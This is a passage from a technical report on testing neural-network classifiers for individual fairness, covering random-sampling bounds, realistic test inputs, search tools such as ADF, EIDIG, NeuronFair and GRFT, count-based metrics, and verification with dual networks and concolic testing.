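When a sample contains no violations, a different calculation gives a usable bound. If the true violation rate is q, the chance that n random draws all miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives the highest rate that the sample leaves open at 95% confidence:

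q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

If 10,000 draws produce no violation, the bound is about 0.03%. Even at that rate, a large input space can contain many discriminatory instances. The next table applies the bound to five of the eight datasets for which Du and Chen give the number of possible inputs.

| Dataset | Records | Possible inputs | Discriminatory instances still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
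| Law School | 20,708 | 9.2 million | 2,800 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 145 million | 43,000 |
| Census Income | 45,222 | 4.81 billion | 1.4 million |
| Credit | 30,000 | 2.01 trillion | 600 million |
| KDD | 284,556 | 4.13 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 trillion |

Drawing ten times as many inputs only divides the values in the last column by ten. To bring the bound below one input, a tester would need about three random draws for every input in the space, which is more work than trying each input once. Random sampling is therefore better suited to measuring common faults than to showing that a classifier has none.

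*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* uses a sample of this size, drawing 100 records from the dataset in each of 100 rounds. Several of its networks had violating pairs even though their sampled rate was zero. The sample was small compared with the input space and came only from recorded people, so even a very large one could have missed violations among other combinations of attribute values.

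### Which applicants the rate describes

In the lender's rate of 3.7%, an applicant with $3,000 of income and $98,000 of debt counts as much as a typical customer. Suppose that everyone who applies at one branch owes $10,000, and that their incomes are spread evenly over the 21 whole thousands from $40,000 to $60,000. Changing only the applicant's sex then changes the loan decision at 7 of those income levels, a violation rate of 33%. The same model has a rate of zero at a private bank that serves only people who earn more than $100,000.

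Galhotra and colleagues call a score "apparent discrimination" if it covers only part of the input space, such as a bank's own customers. The score can be a violation rate or a gap between groups. Themis can calculate it from inputs the user provides, but gives no confidence level, because the score's accuracy depends on how closely those inputs match the people who will apply.

One of their examples is the software Amazon used in 2016 to choose areas for free same-day delivery. The software did not consider race explicitly, but its choices excluded minority neighbourhoods. A tester would see this exclusion only in data that reflect where people of each race live.

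The available comparison suggests that unrealistic combinations lower the measured violation rate. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured deep networks on both random combinations and the records in the original datasets.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Rate on random combinations | Rate on real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | race | 7.1% | 16.3% |
| Census Income | age | 10.7% | 26.9% |
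| German Credit | gender | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| German Credit | age | 42.0% | 42.2% |
| Bank Marketing | age | 25.8% | 27.9% |
| Medical Expenditure Panel Survey | gender | 7.8% | 11.7% |

A likely reason is that many random combinations are extreme, so their scores are too far from the decision boundary for a change of race or age to alter the label. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research finding that a trained model's decision boundary tends to run close to most of the real data. They used only 600 German Credit records, so the small differences in those two rows could easily be due to chance if we treat the records as a sample of a wider pool of borrowers. The differences for Census Income are much too large to be due to chance.

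The rate also depends on how many protected values the tester tries. Xiao and colleagues call a record a discriminatory instance if any other value changes its label. *Concolic Testing* switches each record to one random value. If only one of four alternative race codes changes the label, a random switch finds it a quarter of the time. This may partly explain why 12 Census Income networks in *Concolic Testing* had rates of only 0.8% to 2.5% for race, although they were also different networks. Two published violation rates are comparable only if the testers used the same population and tried the same changes.

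### Invalid and implausible applicants

Drawing every combination of attribute values with equal probability produces unrealistic records, such as married toddlers, unless the tester excludes them. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) warns that such inputs can make a test overstate discrimination, and suggests rules like a minimum age for marriage. The tool in *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021) takes rules of this kind from the user or the data. It generates artificial records that satisfy them, changes the protected attribute in each record and compares the labels.

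Du and Chen restrict each attribute to values in the training data, so age, for example, runs from 17 to 90. They leave out rules that link the protected attribute to anything else, because such rules can themselves be unfair. For instance, a rule about the age at which people have degrees would exclude talented students who graduated young, so the test could not show whether the model treats them fairly.

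Without such rules, a test on Census Income will include female husbands. Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024), in *FairLay-ML*, checked by hand how often such unrealistic cases mislead a tester. In each of 100 test cases, they changed only the sex, then also adjusted related attributes to make the altered person realistic. Changing sex alone indicated discrimination in 20.4% of the cases where the realistic comparison found none, and missed it in 27.5% of the cases where the realistic comparison did find it.

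These percentages are consistent with 10 false alarms and 14 misses. If those counts are right, changing sex alone found 47 discriminatory cases and the realistic comparison found 51, but the two disagreed on 24 of the 100 people. Changing sex alone could therefore give roughly the right violation rate while often identifying the wrong people.

One of the false alarms was a Black cleaner who worked 80 hours a week and whose relationship was "husband". When only his sex changed, the model's prediction fell from more than $50,000 to less. When "husband" also became "wife", the prediction went back above $50,000. Yu and colleagues call the first result false because they expect related attributes to change with sex, an expectation closer to counterfactual fairness than to the same-label requirement. The model does depend on the sex column for this input, but it is doubtful that anyone would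 ever submit the altered row.

People may also disagree about what makes an altered person realistic. Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to create female counterparts for a man in the data, and their answers varied widely. Some students thought a separated person could still count as a husband or wife. Others thought changing the country of origin made the counterpart too different from the original.

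*TabChange* (Dahal, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) tries to make these adjustments automatically. The method first calculates the mutual information between the protected attribute and every other column, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If the mutual information is low for every column, the method changes only the protected attribute. Otherwise, it trains a neural network to compress each record into a code, while a second network is trained to predict the protected attribute from that code. The first network learns to keep information about the attribute out of the code, so that a decoder can rebuild the record with a new protected value and change only what needs to change with it.

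To judge whether the altered records were realistic, they extracted common patterns from each dataset and checked whether the records still followed them. In Census Income, where sex is closely tied to family relationship, 99.8% of the records rebuilt with a different sex did. For race, changing only the code was enough, and every altered record followed the patterns.

Results were much worse on German Credit. The method found only weak links between columns, so it changed nothing except age or sex, yet only 43% and 45% of the altered records passed. Comparing two columns at a time can miss patterns that involve several, which might explain the failures. But with 1,000 records and 20 attributes, some of the extracted patterns may be coincidences. The experiments measured how realistic the altered records were, not how much the adjustments would change a classifier's violation rate.

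### Generating realistic applicants

Another approach generates new applicants who resemble the real ones. *Latent Imitator* does this with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One, the generator, turns lists of random numbers into artificial records, and the other is trained to distinguish these records from real ones. After training, nearby lists of numbers tend to produce similar records, and most of the records look plausible.

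Xiao and colleagues generated a million records from lists of random numbers and asked the classifier under test to label them. Using the records that it labelled with high confidence, they fitted a flat surface in the space of random numbers to separate the two labels. This surface roughly matches the classifier's decision boundary. They then moved each of the million lists straight to the surface, and also tried a point slightly to either side in case the match was inaccurate. They turned these points back into records, changed the protected attribute and compared the labels.

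The naturalness score, which runs from 0 to 100%, is the average of two comparisons between the discriminatory instances and the original dataset. The first measures how closely the values in each column match, for example whether ages have a similar distribution. The second measures whether pairs of columns, such as education and income, are related in the same way. *Latent Imitator* scored between 80% and 83% on every dataset. Three methods that search with a network's internal gradients scored between 63% and 74%, and three that use only the network's outputs scored between 41% and 69%.

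These scores describe whole collections of records, so a few impossible records would barely affect them. They also compare discriminatory instances with the whole population, which is not quite the right standard. If a network discriminates only against applicants with middling incomes, a realistic collection of those applicants will differ from the dataset and score lower as a result. *Latent Imitator* generates a plausible first applicant but then changes only the protected attribute, so the second applicant can still be a woman listed as a husband. Dahal and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier methods for generating natural test cases.

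*Latent Imitator* searches for test cases near the decision boundary, so the share of them that violate the requirement is not an estimate of the violation rate. To estimate the rate for realistic applicants, a tester would have to use the generator's random records without moving them toward the boundary. That estimate could still be wrong if the generator had learned the population badly.

### Whether unlikely inputs matter

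Galhotra and colleagues warn that testing only realistic inputs can hide discrimination. Future applicants may differ from past ones, and the private bank with a violation rate of zero would start to discriminate once it accepted customers with ordinary incomes. Rare faults can also affect many people in a large system. At a violation rate of 0.03%, a model that processes ten million applications would treat about 3,000 people differently because of a protected attribute. Some of these people may be rare in the data because they belong to small minorities, the groups with the most reason to want the test.

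Xiao and colleagues object that unnatural test cases, such as one in which a 10-year-old gets a loan, misrepresent how fair a model is in practice. The largest input space in the earlier table supports their point, because it contains about half a million combinations for every person alive. Almost none of these will ever describe a real person, so a trillion discriminatory instances in that space might harm nobody. Those instances would still prove that the classifier breaks the same-label requirement, but a developer with limited time should first fix the failures likely to affect real applicants.

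*Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2025) combines the two concerns by generating realistic people and studying the worst cases among them. The researchers measure how far a classifier's score moves when the protected attribute changes. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also applied to events such as record temperatures, to fit a curve to the largest changes and estimate the largest change likely in a given number of cases.

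In one Census Income network, changing race from Black to white raised the score by only 0.03 on average. But over 1,000 cases, Monjezi and colleagues expected the largest change to be 0.42 for Black people, compared with 0.14 for white people when their race was changed to Black. With a threshold of 0.5, a rise of 0.42 would change the label for anyone scoring between 0.08 and 0.5.

They then applied a common bias-reduction method to the same network. The average gap in error rates fell from 0.05 to 0.02, but the worst change expected over 2,000 cases rose from 0.47 to 0.81 for Black people and from 0.16 to 0.95 for white people. A tester who looked only at the average gap would have concluded that the network had become fairer.

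These estimates rely on the assumption that the most extreme cases follow the same pattern as the large changes already in the sample. But a deep network may have a small region of inputs where changing race has a much greater effect, and if no sampled applicant falls in that region, the fitted curve will not reflect it.

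## Searching for pairs that break the requirement

A search uses the classifier's response to one input to choose the next, so it is more likely than random sampling to reach a small region of inputs where a protected attribute strongly affects the output. Developers use searches to collect pairs that break the requirement, and can study these pairs or add them to the training data.

Most tools search in two phases. The global phase starts from inputs called seeds and changes their non-protected attributes step by step until it reaches a discriminatory instance. The local phase makes small changes around each instance found and keeps every new input that also violates the requirement. Testers often use 1,000 seeds, allow up to 10 global steps for each, and then take 1,000 local steps around each success. To vary the seeds, many tools sort the training records into clusters of similar people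 and pick from each cluster in turn.

### Why neighbours of a violation often violate too

The lender that adds 0.3 to the score of anyone whose sex is coded 1 shows how both phases work. An applicant with $60,000 of income and $10,000 of debt scores 0.2 if coded 0 and 0.5 if coded 1, and gets the loan either way. Suppose each global step lowers income by $1,000 and raises debt by $1,000, which takes 0.06 off both scores. After four steps, the applicant has $56,000 of income and $14,000 of debt, and the scores are −0.04 and 0.26, so the applicant now gets the loan only if coded 1.

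This input has four immediate neighbours, each with either income or debt changed by $1,000 up or down. Three of them also violate the requirement. The fourth, with $1,000 more income, does not, because its lower score reaches zero and the lender approves both versions. For an applicant with $52,000 of income and the same debt, the scores are −0.2 and 0.1, and all four neighbours violate the requirement.

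Zhang and colleagues give the corresponding reason for deep networks, which is that a well-trained network usually gives similar inputs the same label. A small change to a violating pair therefore often leaves both labels as they were, but not always. Their tool ADF generated 1,000 inputs around each of a set of known violations on Census Income. On average, 598 were discriminatory instances when the protected attribute was age, and 321 when it was sex.

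### Random changes and symbolic execution

Aequitas, the tool from Udeshi and colleagues, picks its first inputs at random. In the local phase, it changes one non-protected attribute at a time, and when a change leads to another violation, it raises the probability of choosing that attribute again. It uses the same probabilities for every seed, although an attribute that matters for one applicant may not matter for another. Zhang and colleagues found that Aequitas often generated duplicate inputs.

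Symbolic Generation (SG), the method from the IBM team, is more systematic. It uses LIME, a tool that approximates a complicated model around one input, to build a small decision tree. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "income above $50,000 and debt below $20,000". SG reverses one condition, then uses a constraint solver to find an input that satisfies the new list. This finds combinations that random changes would probably miss, but building the trees and solving the conditions takes time, and the tree may be a poor approximation of a deep network.

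### Following the gradient

ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder) replaces the approximate tree with the network's own gradient. For each attribute, the gradient shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's output or error, and how fast. Attackers had already used gradients to find tiny changes that make a network mislabel an image. ADF instead has to get two versions of an applicant, differing only in protected attributes, on opposite sides of the decision boundary, because their labels still match if both cross it together.

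The method therefore follows a pair of inputs. Its global phase works like this:

1. Take a seed x and run the network on every version of it that differs only in protected attributes. If any label differs, save x and go to the next seed.
2. Otherwise, choose the version x′ whose output differs most from the output for x.
3. Compute g and g′, the gradients of the network's error at x and at x′, both measured against the seed's recorded label.
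4. For each non-protected attribute i, set dᵢ = sign(gᵢ) if gᵢ and g′ᵢ have the same sign. Set dᵢ = 0 for every other attribute, including the protected ones.
5. Replace x with clip(x + s × d), where the step size s is 1 and "clip" moves any value outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Return to step 1, up to ten times.

Increasing the error usually pushes both versions away from their current label. The classifier's outputs for the two versions differ, so one may cross the decision boundary before the other, as happened with the lender.

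The local phase has the opposite goal, which is to leave the outputs almost unchanged:

6. Give each non-protected attribute the weight wᵢ = 1 / (|gᵢ| + |g′ᵢ|), and divide by the sum of the weights to get a probability. Attributes with little influence on the output get high probabilities.
7. Pick an attribute with these probabilities, raise or lower it by one at random, clip the result and test it as in step 1. Repeat up to a fixed number of times.

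Zhang and colleagues trace one Census Income record through both phases. The record describes a man as a list of numbers, in which the ninth is his sex, the twelfth is his weekly working hours and the last is his native country.

| Stage | Row | Does changing sex change the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 4, 0, 6, 6, 0, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 40, 100 | no |
| Direction d | 0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1 | |
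| After one global step | 4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 41, 39 | yes |
| After one local step | 4, 1, 6, 6, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 40, 39 | yes |

The fifth number was already at its minimum of 0, so clipping cancels the decrease. The last number starts at 100, a code for a missing country. Subtracting 1 gives 99, which clipping reduces to 39, the highest valid country code. A single step has changed the man's country from missing to a specific one. Country codes have no natural order, so two rows that are close together as numbers can describe quite different people.

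In the local phase, the search picks working hours with a probability of 0.612, far higher than for any other attribute. Here it picks them and lowers them from 41 to 40. The result counts as a second discriminatory instance, although it describes the same man working one hour less.

ADF found far more instances than the earlier tools. With age as the protected attribute on Census Income, it found 256,980, compared with 6,045 for Aequitas. Much of the gap came from the global phase, in which 658 of ADF's 1,000 attempts succeeded and only 101 of Aequitas's did. Each success then led to another 1,000 local attempts. ADF's local method also found more instances around the same seeds, with an average of 598 to Aequitas's 216.

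On average, 41.5% of SG's inputs and 42.8% of ADF's violated the requirement, but SG produced fewer inputs. In 500 seconds on the same Census Income task, SG found 544 discriminatory instances and ADF found 3,453. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own version of SG because its code was not public, so the original may have been faster.

### Momentum, neurons and entropy

Zhang and Zhang, in *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search*, published in 2021, present EIDIG, which makes two main changes to ADF. In the global phase it adds momentum, which means that each step also takes account of earlier gradients. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, give the update as

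m ← 0.5 × m + g,

with a separate running total for each member of the pair. Here g is the gradient of the network's confidence in its current label, so the search moves against the sign of m wherever the two totals agree. If an attribute's gradient is 1 at the first step and −0.3 at the second, the total is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the search keeps going in its original direction. This helps it get past small bumps in the network's output.

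EIDIG also saves time in the local phase by recalculating the probabilities only every five steps, since successive inputs differ only slightly and their gradients are probably similar. Zhang and Zhang report that EIDIG finds 19% more discriminatory instances than the previous best method, with a speed-up of 121%.

*NeuronFair* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) identifies the neurons that react most to a protected attribute. It runs many pairs of inputs that differ only in an attribute such as sex, and averages the absolute change in each neuron's activation. It then picks the layer with the strongest reactions overall and treats the neurons above a threshold as "biased". In one 64-neuron layer, about a third of the neurons passed the threshold. When Zheng and colleagues set such neurons to zero, discrimination fell, which supports the claim that they contribute to it.

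The search then changes the input to drive the biased neurons' activations for x and x′ further apart. It also includes a random 5% of the layer's neurons, and changes the selection from time to time, so that it does not keep producing the same kind of input. Starting from a hidden layer shortens the gradient calculation. A gradient calculated back through many layers can shrink almost to zero, which leaves ADF or EIDIG with no direction to follow.

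DICE, the tool from *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, measures how much information about the protected attributes affects the decision. It uses entropy, which is zero if all versions of an applicant that differ only in protected attributes get the same output, one bit if the outputs split evenly into two groups, and two bits if they split evenly into four. The global phase looks for inputs where this entropy is largest, according to the survey *Fairness Testing: A Comprehensive Survey and Analysis of Trends* (2022). Like HyFair, DICE can therefore distinguish an applicant whose outputs vary widely from one whose outputs fall into two groups.

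Quan, Li and colleagues, in *Dissecting Global Search*, left DICE out of their main comparison. In their trials, DICE took more than four times as long as ADF and found slightly more violations, because its global phase passed along many inputs that did not violate the requirement. That is a fair objection if the tester wants to collect violating pairs quickly, but not if the tester wants to know how severe the worst cases are.

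### Searching without access to the network

ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair and DICE are white-box methods, which need the network's weights, gradients or neurons. An outside auditor usually has to use a black-box method, which needs only outputs. MAFT estimates the gradients that EIDIG would have computed. If f(x) is the model's probability for a label, the estimate for attribute i is

gᵢ ≈ (f(x with attribute i raised by h) − f(x)) / h.

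In the small loan network from the start of this report, raising the green applicant's income by one unit ($10,000) lifts the score from 0.73 to 0.82, so the estimated gradient for income is about 0.09. Estimating the full gradient takes one run for the original input and one for each attribute, though the tester can submit the altered inputs in one batch. Wang and colleagues recommend h = 1, the smallest possible change to a whole-number code. The estimates became much less useful when h was a millionth or less.

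MAFT found almost 15 times as many discriminatory instances as Aequitas. It found 5.6% more than EIDIG and was 16% slower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Access to the weights therefore seems to matter little for this kind of search, at least on networks with six layers and tables of up to 137 columns.

The method does need probabilities. If a lender reveals only "approve" or "refuse", raising one attribute by one unit usually doesn't change the output, so the estimated gradient is zero. The terms "white-box" and "black-box" can obscure such differences in access. *FairLint-DL* (2026), for example, lists MAFT as white-box, although MAFT doesn't use the network's internals. The paper lists Aequitas, SG, ExpGA and a newer tool called AFT as black-box.

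### More seeds or more steps

Quan and colleagues asked how a tester should divide a fixed amount of work between the phases. They allowed a total of 100,000 local steps and varied the number of global violations those steps started from.

| Starting violations × local steps for each | EIDIG | ADF | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1,000 | 15,438 | 17,694 | 13,232 |
| 200 × 500 | 19,332 | 21,623 | 16,223 |
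| 400 × 250 | 23,058 | 25,341 | 19,296 |
| 500 × 200 | 24,834 | 27,525 | 20,984 |

Using five times as many starting points raised the number of pairs found by 56% to 61%, probably because a long local search keeps returning to inputs it has already tried, while a new starting point moves the search to a new area.

The experiment leaves out the work of finding the starting points. Quan and colleagues consider this work small, since each seed gets only ten global steps. That is reasonable for a model with many violations. But on one group of models that developers had repaired, ADF found an average of only 63 starting points from 1,000 seeds. At that rate, finding 500 would take about 8,000 seeds and nearly 80,000 global steps, almost as much work as the whole local search.

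Their tool, GRFT (2025), tackles this with a better global search. It uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by combining and altering the best ones:

1. Make 100 variants of a seed by randomly changing its non-protected attributes.
2. Give each variant a fitness score, the sum of the differences between its output probabilities and those of every version that differs only in protected attributes.
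3. If any variants are discriminatory instances, save them all and stop.
4. Otherwise, choose pairs of parents with high fitness, exchange some of their attribute values, randomly change a few non-protected attributes, and repeat from step 2.

One seed can produce several violations, while the global phases of ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair stop at the first one. GRFT's local phase is deliberately simple. It picks a non-protected attribute at random, moves it up or down by one, and undoes the change if the result does not violate the requirement. ExpGA, an earlier black-box tool, has the reverse design. It uses an explanation method to choose promising seeds and a genetic algorithm for the local phase.

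Quan and colleagues tested original networks and networks that developers had already tried to make fairer. One repair method, called Faire, dampens neurons linked to protected attributes. Another method trains the network on extra copies of each record, with the protected attributes changed and the label kept the same. The table gives the average number of pairs found that break the requirement, over five datasets.

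| Networks | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | ExpGA | GRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 146,628 | 150,672 | 138,732 | 13,283 | 305,820 |
| Repaired with Faire | 90,542 | 90,517 | 82,228 | 3,753 | 278,344 |
| Trained on altered copies | 979 | 840 | 2,011 | 620 | 7,217 |

On the Faire networks, GRFT found about three times as many instances as EIDIG and took 84 seconds instead of 8,727. But one dataset of law students, which supplied 909,300 of GRFT's instances, dominates the average. GRFT found more instances than EIDIG on all five datasets, but NeuronFair found more than GRFT on two of them, and ExpGA found more than GRFT on a third. On the original Bank Marketing network, GRFT found 138,389 instances and EIDIG found 257,761. The paper's statement that GRFT finds the most on every dataset is therefore wrong, although its lead is usually large.

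The last row of the table is better evidence for the design, because GRFT led on every dataset in that row. From 1,000 seeds, its global phase found an average of 2,652 discriminatory instances in these networks, compared with 112 for NeuronFair and fewer for ADF and EIDIG. Quan and colleagues suggest that fairer models have smoother gradients, which give a search less guidance.

They also swapped phases between GRFT and EIDIG, using 1,000 Census Income seeds and 100 local steps. GRFT alone found 13,079 violations in 1.8 seconds. GRFT's global phase with EIDIG's local phase found 23,039 but took 706 seconds. EIDIG's global phase with random local steps found 2,340. Using gradients therefore still finds more violations per local step, but random steps are faster. Part of that speed comes from the implementation, since GRFT processes its seeds in batches, which is harder with the other methods.

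Better seeds can improve a search without changing its method. In *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022) train a second model on the same records with the protected attributes altered. Where the two models disagree about a person, changing that person's protected attributes is more likely to change the original model's label. They check these cases and keep the ones that violate the requirement as seeds.

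To vary the seeds, they calculate how much each attribute contributed to the difference between the models, group seeds with similar explanations, and take some from each group. With these seeds, the average number of pairs that Aequitas, SG, ADF and EIDIG found rose from 1,803 to 3,038.

### Letting a related attribute vary

The methods described so far use pairs that differ only in protected attributes. Du and Chen relax this restriction during the search with CausalFT, which testers can add to other tools. It estimates a causal graph from the training data and picks the non-protected attribute on which the protected one has the strongest direct effect. In Census Income, this is family relationship for sex and marital status for age.

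During the search, the two people in a pair may differ in the protected attribute, the chosen attribute or both. The tool changes only the remaining attributes. This widens the range of pairs it tries and avoids using search steps on the two attributes that are meant to stay varied.

Counting such pairs as violations would test a different requirement, because a network that ignored sex but treated husbands differently from unmarried people would fail. The change can also be larger than the relaxed same-label requirement allows, because the chosen attribute can take any value.

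Du and Chen avoid this problem by returning to the strict definition at the end. CausalFT counts an input produced by the search only if the test data contains a real record that differs from it in the protected attribute alone and gets a different label. The final figures therefore cover only violations of the same-label requirement in which at least one person comes from the dataset, which makes the cases more realistic.

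CausalFT improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 cases, or 93%. The cases combine 18 protected attributes from eight datasets with six search tools, four models and three measures. One measure is the share of generated inputs that are discriminatory instances. The other two are gaps between groups in approval rates and in true positive rates, so two thirds of the cases do not concern violating pairs. A larger gap among generated inputs is also hard to interpret, because it depends on which applicants the search generated.

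CausalFT often increased the number of violating pairs only modestly. In one of the clearer cases, on the Dutch dataset with sex as the protected attribute, NeuronFair found 3,020 discriminatory instances among 10,000 generated inputs without CausalFT and 3,440 with it. When EIDIG was used on Census Income, also with sex as the protected attribute, adding CausalFT slightly lowered the share of discriminatory instances on both neural networks. Du and Chen also tried choosing the extra attribute by correlation instead of causation. The causal choice did better in 64% of cases, and the results were similar in about a third, sometimes because both methods had picked the same attribute.

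### What the number of finds measures

Nearly all these comparisons rank tools by how many distinct discriminatory instances they find, but that number depends heavily on how much searching is done. Zhang and colleagues found that ADF's total rose steadily as they added seeds, so a tester could report a larger number for the same network by running the tool longer.

Results differ between studies even when the settings are similar. The next table shows what each study found on Census Income with sex as the protected attribute. Each research group trained its own network.

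| Tool | ADF study | NeuronFair study | GRFT study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 2,930 | 1,995 | not tested |
| ADF | 47,644 | 33,365 | 50,331 |
| EIDIG | not tested | 57,386 | 57,130 |
| NeuronFair | not tested | 122,370 | 22,366 |
| GRFT | not tested | not tested | 222,461 |

NeuronFair found more than twice as many instances as EIDIG in its own study, but fewer than half as many in the GRFT study. For ADF on COMPAS with race, the total was 12,335 in the NeuronFair study, where Zheng and colleagues spread the data over 400 columns, and 150 in the GRFT study. The extra columns may explain some of that difference, because they give a search more rows with slight differences to count.

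The number of violations depends on how finely the lender records its data. With income and debt in whole thousands, 757 combinations violate the requirement. If the lender recorded both in whole hundreds, 75,075 would, about a hundred times as many, although the loan formula would be the same and the violation rate would stay at 3.7%.

A large total is therefore poor evidence that a model discriminates often. Zheng and colleagues also checked random inputs. On Bank Marketing, only 1.38% of random inputs were discriminatory instances with respect to age, yet NeuronFair found 302,821 such instances. On German Credit, the rate for age was 30.90%, but NeuronFair found only 255,971. A developer who compared the two totals would wrongly conclude that the Bank Marketing network was the more discriminatory.

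Small totals can mislead as well. No tool found any violations in two networks that developers had repaired with multitask learning. Quan and colleagues explain that these networks had become so inaccurate that they gave every input the same output.

Tools remove exact duplicates before counting, but near-duplicates remain. In the Census Income example, if the probabilities stayed the same, 61% of the local steps would change only the man's working hours. A tool could then count dozens of instances that all come from one fault affecting one kind of person, and it would score higher than a tool that found ten unrelated faults.

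Some studies instead report the success rate, the share of distinct generated inputs that violate the requirement. When the number of inputs is fixed, as in Du and Chen's experiments, the success rate depends much less on search effort. Near-duplicates can still inflate it, and it is not a violation rate either. NeuronFair's success rate on Bank Marketing was 47.76%, about 35 times the violation rate among random inputs.

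Zheng and colleagues propose a measure of diversity that compares two tools. They draw a small neighbourhood around every find and calculate

diversity of A relative to B = (share of B's finds near one of A's) / (share of A's finds near one of B's).

If A's neighbourhoods contain 80% of B's finds and B's contain only 50% of A's, the ratio is 1.6, so A has covered more of the input space. The ratio depends on the size of the neighbourhoods, and a tool with more finds has an advantage. To prevent this advantage, Zheng and colleagues gave each tool the same ten seeds and the same number of local finds.

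NeuronFair also measures coverage, the share of a network's biased neurons that the test cases activate. This can reveal parts of the network that a search never exercised. But the list of biased neurons comes from NeuronFair's own analysis, so the measure favours tools that target those neurons. Activating a neuron also doesn't show that it caused a particular decision.

Ma, Tian and colleagues group seeds by their explanations. Grouping the pairs a search finds in the same way comes closer to counting separate faults. Quan and colleagues consider the problem unsolved, because clusters of similar inputs do not necessarily correspond to separate causes. They add that most tools alter inputs in similar ways, which limits the variety of pairs they can find.

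In their comparison, GRFT found 72,729 discriminatory instances that ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair had all missed, and only 259 that overlapped with what those tools found. This suggests that each search leaves many instances undiscovered, so if any one of these tools found nothing, that would be weak evidence that a network has no violating pairs.

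## Proving that no violating pair exists

A search can miss a violating pair that exists. In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, a search checked whether changing the sex of any of 1,500 applicants would change the label they got from a German Credit network with 24 neurons. It found no such applicant in more than 14 hours of recorded run time. Another tool, Fairify, found a violating pair for the same network within its 30-minute limit. Apparently, the fault affected none of the 1,500 applicants.

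Verification tries to answer the question for every applicant at once. A verifier takes a network and a specified set of inputs, and returns either a proof that the set contains no violating pair or an example of one. If it runs out of time, it returns no answer.

### Two copies of one network

Most neural network verifiers check properties of a single output, such as whether it can exceed a given value, but the same-label requirement involves comparing two outputs. In *DeepGemini* (2023), Xie, Zhang and colleagues made this comparison possible by joining two identical copies of the network into one larger network. PyFair, the tool from *Concolic Testing*, uses the same construction, which the paper calls a dual network.

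The copies share the non-protected attributes n but have separate protected attributes, p and p′. Suppose a neuron in the first layer of the original computes the weighted sum a × p + b × n + c. In the dual network it becomes two neurons, which compute

a × p + b × n + c and a × p′ + b × n + c.

After the first layer, the copies do not interact until a final step compares their labels. The dual network outputs 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match.

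Let D₂ be the set of all triples (p, n, p′) for which (p, n) and (p′, n) are both valid inputs and p ≠ p′. The equivalence theorem in *Concolic Testing* states that a deterministic classifier has a violating pair if and only if its dual network outputs 1 for at least one triple in D₂. A violating pair (p, n) and (p′, n) gives a triple in D₂ on which the labels differ, so the output is 1. Conversely, if the output is 1 for a triple in D₂, then (p, n) and (p′, n) are valid inputs that differ only in protected attributes and get different labels, so they are a violating pair.

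The theorem is useful because existing verifiers can check whether this network can ever output 1. Xie and colleagues, for instance, used the general-purpose verifier Marabou for this.

PyFair checks whether a violating pair exists using concolic ("concrete" plus "symbolic") testing, which runs the network on actual numbers and also records the formula that each neuron computes. *Concolic Testing* demonstrates this on a small network with a protected input x and a non-protected input y, so the dual network takes x, y and a second protected value, x′.

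1. PyFair starts from (0, 5, 0). The first neuron computes x − y, which is −5, so it is inactive. PyFair records the condition "x − y > 0" as false, and does the same for the other neurons. Together these conditions describe the path that the input took through the network.
2. PyFair reverses one of the conditions and asks a constraint solver for an input that fits the new list. A constraint solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a set of conditions or proves that none exist. It returns (1, 0, 2), which makes x − y positive, but both copies still give the same label.
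3. Four more rounds also fail to produce different labels.
4. In the seventh round, the solver returns (1, 2, 0), and the labels differ. The violating pair is (1, 2) and (0, 2).

SG, one of the search tools described earlier, also reverses conditions, but it takes them from a decision tree that only approximates the network. PyFair uses the network's own conditions, so it can prove that no violating pair exists by checking every path. When the researchers set the weights leaving x to zero, the solver needed 12 rounds to check every path. Each path was either impossible or gave matching labels, so the altered network has no violating pair.

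### Splitting the network into cases

Once we fix which ReLU neurons are active, the whole network reduces to weighted sums, and solvers handle those well.

The small loan network from the start of this report has only two hidden neurons, so we can go through its cases by hand. Let m be half the applicant's income minus the requested loan, in tens of thousands of dollars. Then capacity is ReLU(m + savings) and strain is ReLU(0.6 × race − m). The lender approves anyone whose final score is at least 0.7, which requires capacity − strain to be at least about 0.85.

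The dual network has a green copy and a purple copy. Together they have four hidden neurons, each either active or inactive, which gives 16 combinations. Most of these are impossible. The capacity neuron, for example, does not depend on race, so it is active in both copies or in neither. The possible combinations fall into four cases.

| Active neurons | Capacity − strain, green | Capacity − strain, purple | Can the labels differ? |
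|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity inactive | 0 or less | 0 or less | no, the lender refuses both |
| Capacity only | m + savings | m + savings | no |
| Capacity, and strain in the purple copy | m + savings | 2m + savings − 0.6 | yes |
| Capacity, and strain in both copies | 2m + savings | 2m + savings − 0.6 | yes |

In the third case, the solver looks for values that satisfy 0 ≤ m < 0.6, m + savings ≥ 0.85 and 2m + savings < 1.45. One solution is m = 0 and savings = 1, which describes the applicant with $40,000 of income whom the lender approved as green and refused as purple. To prove the network fair, the solver would have had to show that none of the four cases has a solution.

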